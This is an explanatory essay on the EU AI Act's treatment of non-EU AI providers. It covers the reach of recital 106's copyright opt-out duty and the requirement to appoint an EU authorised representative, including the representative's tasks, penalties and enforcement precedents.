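Defenders of the recital can reply that the duty is a condition for selling a model in the EU. On this view, the Oregon laboratory's copying remains lawful under US law, and a French newspaper gains no right to sue over it. But the laboratory can sell the model in France only if it respected the newspaper's opt-out, and the Commission can fine it if it didn't.

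EU law already contains conditions of this kind. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that the EU could keep a cosmetic off the market if its maker relied on animal tests done outside the EU to show that its ingredients were safe. The court was concerned that companies could otherwise evade the EU's ban on such tests by doing them elsewhere. The reasoning in recital 106 is similar, and the ruling suggests that the EU has the power to set such a condition.

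It doesn't settle whether the legislators used that power. Article 53 requires a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright", and if that law doesn't apply to copying outside the EU, a provider could argue that its policy need not cover copying there. But then the duty would require very little of most American and Chinese providers, and a European company could avoid much of it by training abroad. The article also specifically mentions opt-outs, so a court could read it as requiring providers to respect them wherever they train. That reading is plausible enough for the recital to support it, but a court would have to accept that the legislators left an important part of the rule out of the article.

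The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, is closer to the broad reading. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to have a copyright policy for every general-purpose model they place on the EU market, and to follow website owners' machine-readable opt-outs when they crawl the web for training data. The chapter makes no exception for crawling or training outside the EU. But the code is voluntary, so its terms don't show what the law requires of companies that refuse to sign.

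Even the broad reading would leave some advantages in place. The Commission's 2025 guidelines don't require providers to retrain models that were on the market before August 2025 if retraining is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, although providers must disclose and justify not doing so. A company that copied a large amount of opted-out text in earlier years may therefore keep the benefit in its older models, while a new EU company has to respect opt-outs from the start.

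Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must show in another way that they comply with Article 53. If the Commission fined either company for ignoring opt-outs while training in the United States, the company could challenge the fine in the EU courts, which would have to decide how much weight to give recital 106.

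## Why must a non-EU provider appoint a representative in the EU?

The Commission would know where to send a decision fining Meta, which runs its European business from Dublin. But inspectors can't visit a laboratory with no office, staff or bank account in the EU, and it may not answer letters. The AI Act therefore requires such a provider to appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that accepts a written mandate to carry out certain tasks and deal with the authorities.

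### The official reason

A non-EU provider must appoint a representative because, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 82*, someone established in the EU must be able "under all circumstances" to give authorities the information they need on whether an AI system complies. The recital gives two purposes, enforcement and a level playing field, and refers to the different ways in which companies supply digital products. A toy from Shenzhen usually reaches Europe through an importer, but software can go straight from a server in Oregon to a customer in Lyon, with nobody in between who has seen the technical documentation.

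The recital doesn't explain how a representative makes competition fairer. Presumably, if authorities can't check foreign firms, those firms can ignore the rules while their European competitors pay to comply. If so, fairness is a result of enforcement, not a separate argument. The recital also mentions only AI systems, although the Act puts the same duty on providers of general-purpose models. The reasoning also applies to these models, since many of them reach customers from servers abroad.

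The requirement to appoint a representative comes from EU product law. Friedl (2025) finds similar duties in the Medical Devices Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, among others. Article 27 of the GDPR requires most non-EU companies covered by its Article 3(2) to appoint a representative in writing. It exempts those that process data only occasionally and with little risk.

### The importer condition

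Under Article 25 of the European Commission's 2021 proposal, a non-EU provider needed a representative only "where an importer cannot be identified". An importer is a firm in the EU that places a non-EU company's system on the market there. The proposal already required importers to give authorities documentation and cooperate with them, so a representative was a fallback. A US recruitment company that sold its software through an importer in Paris would not have needed one.

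The final Act requires a representative whether or not the provider has an importer. The Council of the EU had dropped the exemption for providers with importers by November 2022, when ambassadors sent its general approach to ministers. France probably removed it that February, when it held the Council's rotating presidency and circulated a redraft. The redraft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), required importers to check that the provider had appointed a representative, which would have been pointless if providers with importers didn't need one.

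The French presidency said it made its other changes to the article to match the representative's duties to the importer's and to rebalance responsibilities along the supply chain. Neither aim explains why a provider that has an importer also needs a representative, and the summaries of changes that accompanied the Council's later drafts don't address the question.

Medical device law may have been the model. The EU's general market surveillance rules require one responsible firm in the EU, which can be an importer or a representative, whereas the Medical Devices Regulation requires a representative even if there is an importer. The French redraft also made representatives share liability for defective systems, as that regulation does in some cases.

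One practical argument for the change is that a provider may have several importers in different countries, and another is that a small reseller may know little about the product. But the general approach also required importers to keep the main certificates for ten years and to make sure authorities could get the technical documentation. So where there is an importer, the representative is a second contact for much the same documents. The recital's opening sentence has barely changed since 2021, so the Act now uses the Commission's reason for a fallback to justify a universal duty.

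### The representative's tasks

The European Commission's *Article 22* page sets out the duties for high-risk systems, which don't apply yet. Article 54 sets out the duties for general-purpose models, and its opening paragraphs appear in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

| Step | High-risk systems (Article 22) | General-purpose models (Article 54) |
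|---|---|---|
| Provider signs a written mandate | Before making the system available in the EU | Before placing the model on the EU market |
| Representative checks | That the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and declaration of conformity and carried out the conformity assessment | That the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties |
| Keeps for ten years | Those documents, any certificate from an outside assessor and the provider's contact details | The technical documentation and the provider's contact details |
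| Answers reasoned requests | From national authorities, including for logs the provider controls | From the AI Office |
| Cooperates | In any action authorities take on the system, especially to reduce risks | In any action authorities take on the model |
| If the provider seems to be breaking the rules | Ends the mandate and tells the market surveillance authority, and any outside assessor, why | Ends the mandate and tells the AI Office why |

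In both cases, authorities can contact the representative in addition to or instead of the provider, and the provider must enable the representative to do its job.

The representative of a high-risk provider must also register the system in the EU database or, if the provider registers it, check only the representative's own name and contact details in the entry. The Council had wanted the representative to check eleven items.

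Article 54 requires a much wider check. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*, the representative must verify that the provider has fulfilled its duties under Article 53 and, for models with systemic risk, Article 55. These duties include having a copyright policy and assessing and reducing the risks. A compliance firm in Dublin can confirm that a risk assessment exists, but it is much less likely to be able to judge whether a laboratory has properly tested its model's ability to help someone build a weapon.

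Providers of open-source models don't need a representative if they release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. This exemption doesn't apply if the model presents systemic risk (*Article 54*, euaiact.com). Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that excludes commercial use or very large users doesn't qualify as open-source. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

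The exemption for open models is hard to reconcile with "under all circumstances". Anyone can inspect an open model, which makes some documentation less necessary, but its provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a small laboratory in Hangzhou does neither, the AI Office has no representative in the EU to contact.

### One laboratory, from mandate to request

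Suppose the laboratory in Oregon has no European subsidiary, and its model took more than 10^25 operations to train. Before opening its API to French customers, the laboratory signs a mandate with a compliance firm in Dublin and sends it the technical documentation, which covers the model's architecture, training data, computing power and energy use. The firm checks the documentation and whether the laboratory has met its other duties, and keeps a copy of the documentation until ten years after the launch. If the AI Office asks for the mandate, the firm must supply it in an official EU language.

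Some months later, the firm in Vienna that builds recruitment software on the model complains to the AI Office that the laboratory won't explain the model's limitations. The AI Office can start with an informal discussion. If that fails, the Commission can send a formal request, which must give its purpose, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers. The Commission can send the request to the representative in Dublin instead of the laboratory in Oregon. The representative can answer some of it from its files, but needs the laboratory to provide internal test results.

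If the laboratory refuses to cooperate, the Dublin firm has reason to think that its client is breaking the Act, so it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office gets a warning from someone who has seen the documents, but it loses its contact in the EU just when it needs one. The laboratory has to find another representative, and any sensible candidate will ask why the last one left. The Medical Devices Regulation has rules for handing over the files when a manufacturer changes representative, but Articles 22 and 54 of the AI Act don't, so it isn't clear who keeps the documents for the rest of the ten years.

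The Act also sets no threshold for how serious a breach must be before a representative resigns. The Council's general approach would have required "sufficient reasons", but the final text requires only that the representative "considers or has reason to consider" that the provider is breaking the rules. Read literally, this means one late update to a document could end the relationship. In practice, a representative will probably give its client time to fix the problem, partly because the client pays its fees. For the same reason, it may not look very hard for problems.

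Large developers can avoid some of these difficulties. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all have Irish subsidiaries, and a subsidiary can accept the mandate. It has closer access to the parent's engineers than an outside firm, but even less independence. Other providers can hire a specialist such as Mätzler's firm. Outsiders can't easily find out who represents a model provider, because the representative only has to show the mandate to the AI Office on request. For high-risk systems, however, the EU database will include the representative's name.

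### Is the duty fair to foreign firms?

Providers based in the EU don't need a representative, so the Act treats foreign providers differently on this point. The European Parliament and the Council wrote in recital 7 that the rules for high-risk AI systems should be non-discriminatory and in line with the EU's trade commitments.

The obvious defence of this requirement is that EU authorities can already enforce the Act against a company in Milan. Inspectors can visit its office and read its files, and a court can seize its money. A representative gives authorities only a foreign company's files and someone to talk to, so the foreign company is still less exposed to enforcement than its Italian competitor. This defence seems good for a provider that sells directly over the internet, but it is weaker for one that has an importer, because it has to pay for a second contact in the EU.

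Appointing a representative also costs some foreign firms more than others. A large American company can appoint its Irish subsidiary for very little, while a three-person company in Nairobi has to hire someone. The AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's exemption for occasional, low-risk activity, so a small provider of a high-risk system needs a representative even if it has only one customer in the EU.

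### Penalties for the representative

Under Article 99 of the Act, a representative that neglects its duties under Article 22 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a compliance firm with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models but doesn't mention their representatives. These representatives, who must carry out the wider check, therefore seem to face no fine for doing it badly.

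Neither Article 22 nor Article 54 makes a representative pay for the provider's breaches. The Council of the European Union wanted the representative to share the provider's liability for defective systems, and its consolidated draft of June 2022 added a recital to explain this. The final Article 22 has no such clause. However, the EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon impose a similar liability. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim from its representative. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, so it would help a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic system but not a job applicant excluded by a biased ranking.

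### Providers that appoint nobody

If a non-EU provider of a high-risk system has no representative, the market surveillance authority must order it to appoint one. If the provider still doesn't, the authority must restrict the system, ban it or have it withdrawn. Importers must also refuse a system whose provider has no representative, so private companies will do some of the checking. A fine is less certain, because the Act's 3% maximum for providers applies to the duties listed in Article 16, which don't include appointing a representative. A fine may therefore depend on national law.

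For general-purpose models, the Commission can use the enforcement powers listed by title on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 54* page, and it can fine a provider that does not appoint a representative.

The fine can be hard to collect from an American provider with no assets in the EU, because American courts generally don't enforce other governments' penalties. The closest precedents are fines under the GDPR. In 2021 the Dutch privacy authority announced a fine of €525,000 for Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses, because it had no EU representative. Between 2022 and 2024, the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch authorities fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no EU office, a total of more than €90 million. Clearview called the Dutch fine unenforceable. The Dutch authority said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors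 personally liable.

Clearview also said it had no customers in the EU, so the authorities had little income to threaten. Most providers under the AI Act do have customers there. When Italy's privacy authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it. Within days, its app had disappeared from Italian app stores and the authority had ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. None of this required a representative. But blocking works much less well against a model that people have already downloaded, because their copies keep running whatever the provider does.

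The duty to appoint a representative therefore works best on companies that want to stay in the EU market, because a company that intends to ignore the authorities is unlikely to appoint one. For companies that want to stay, the duty is a reason to keep their documents in order, and it saves authorities time.
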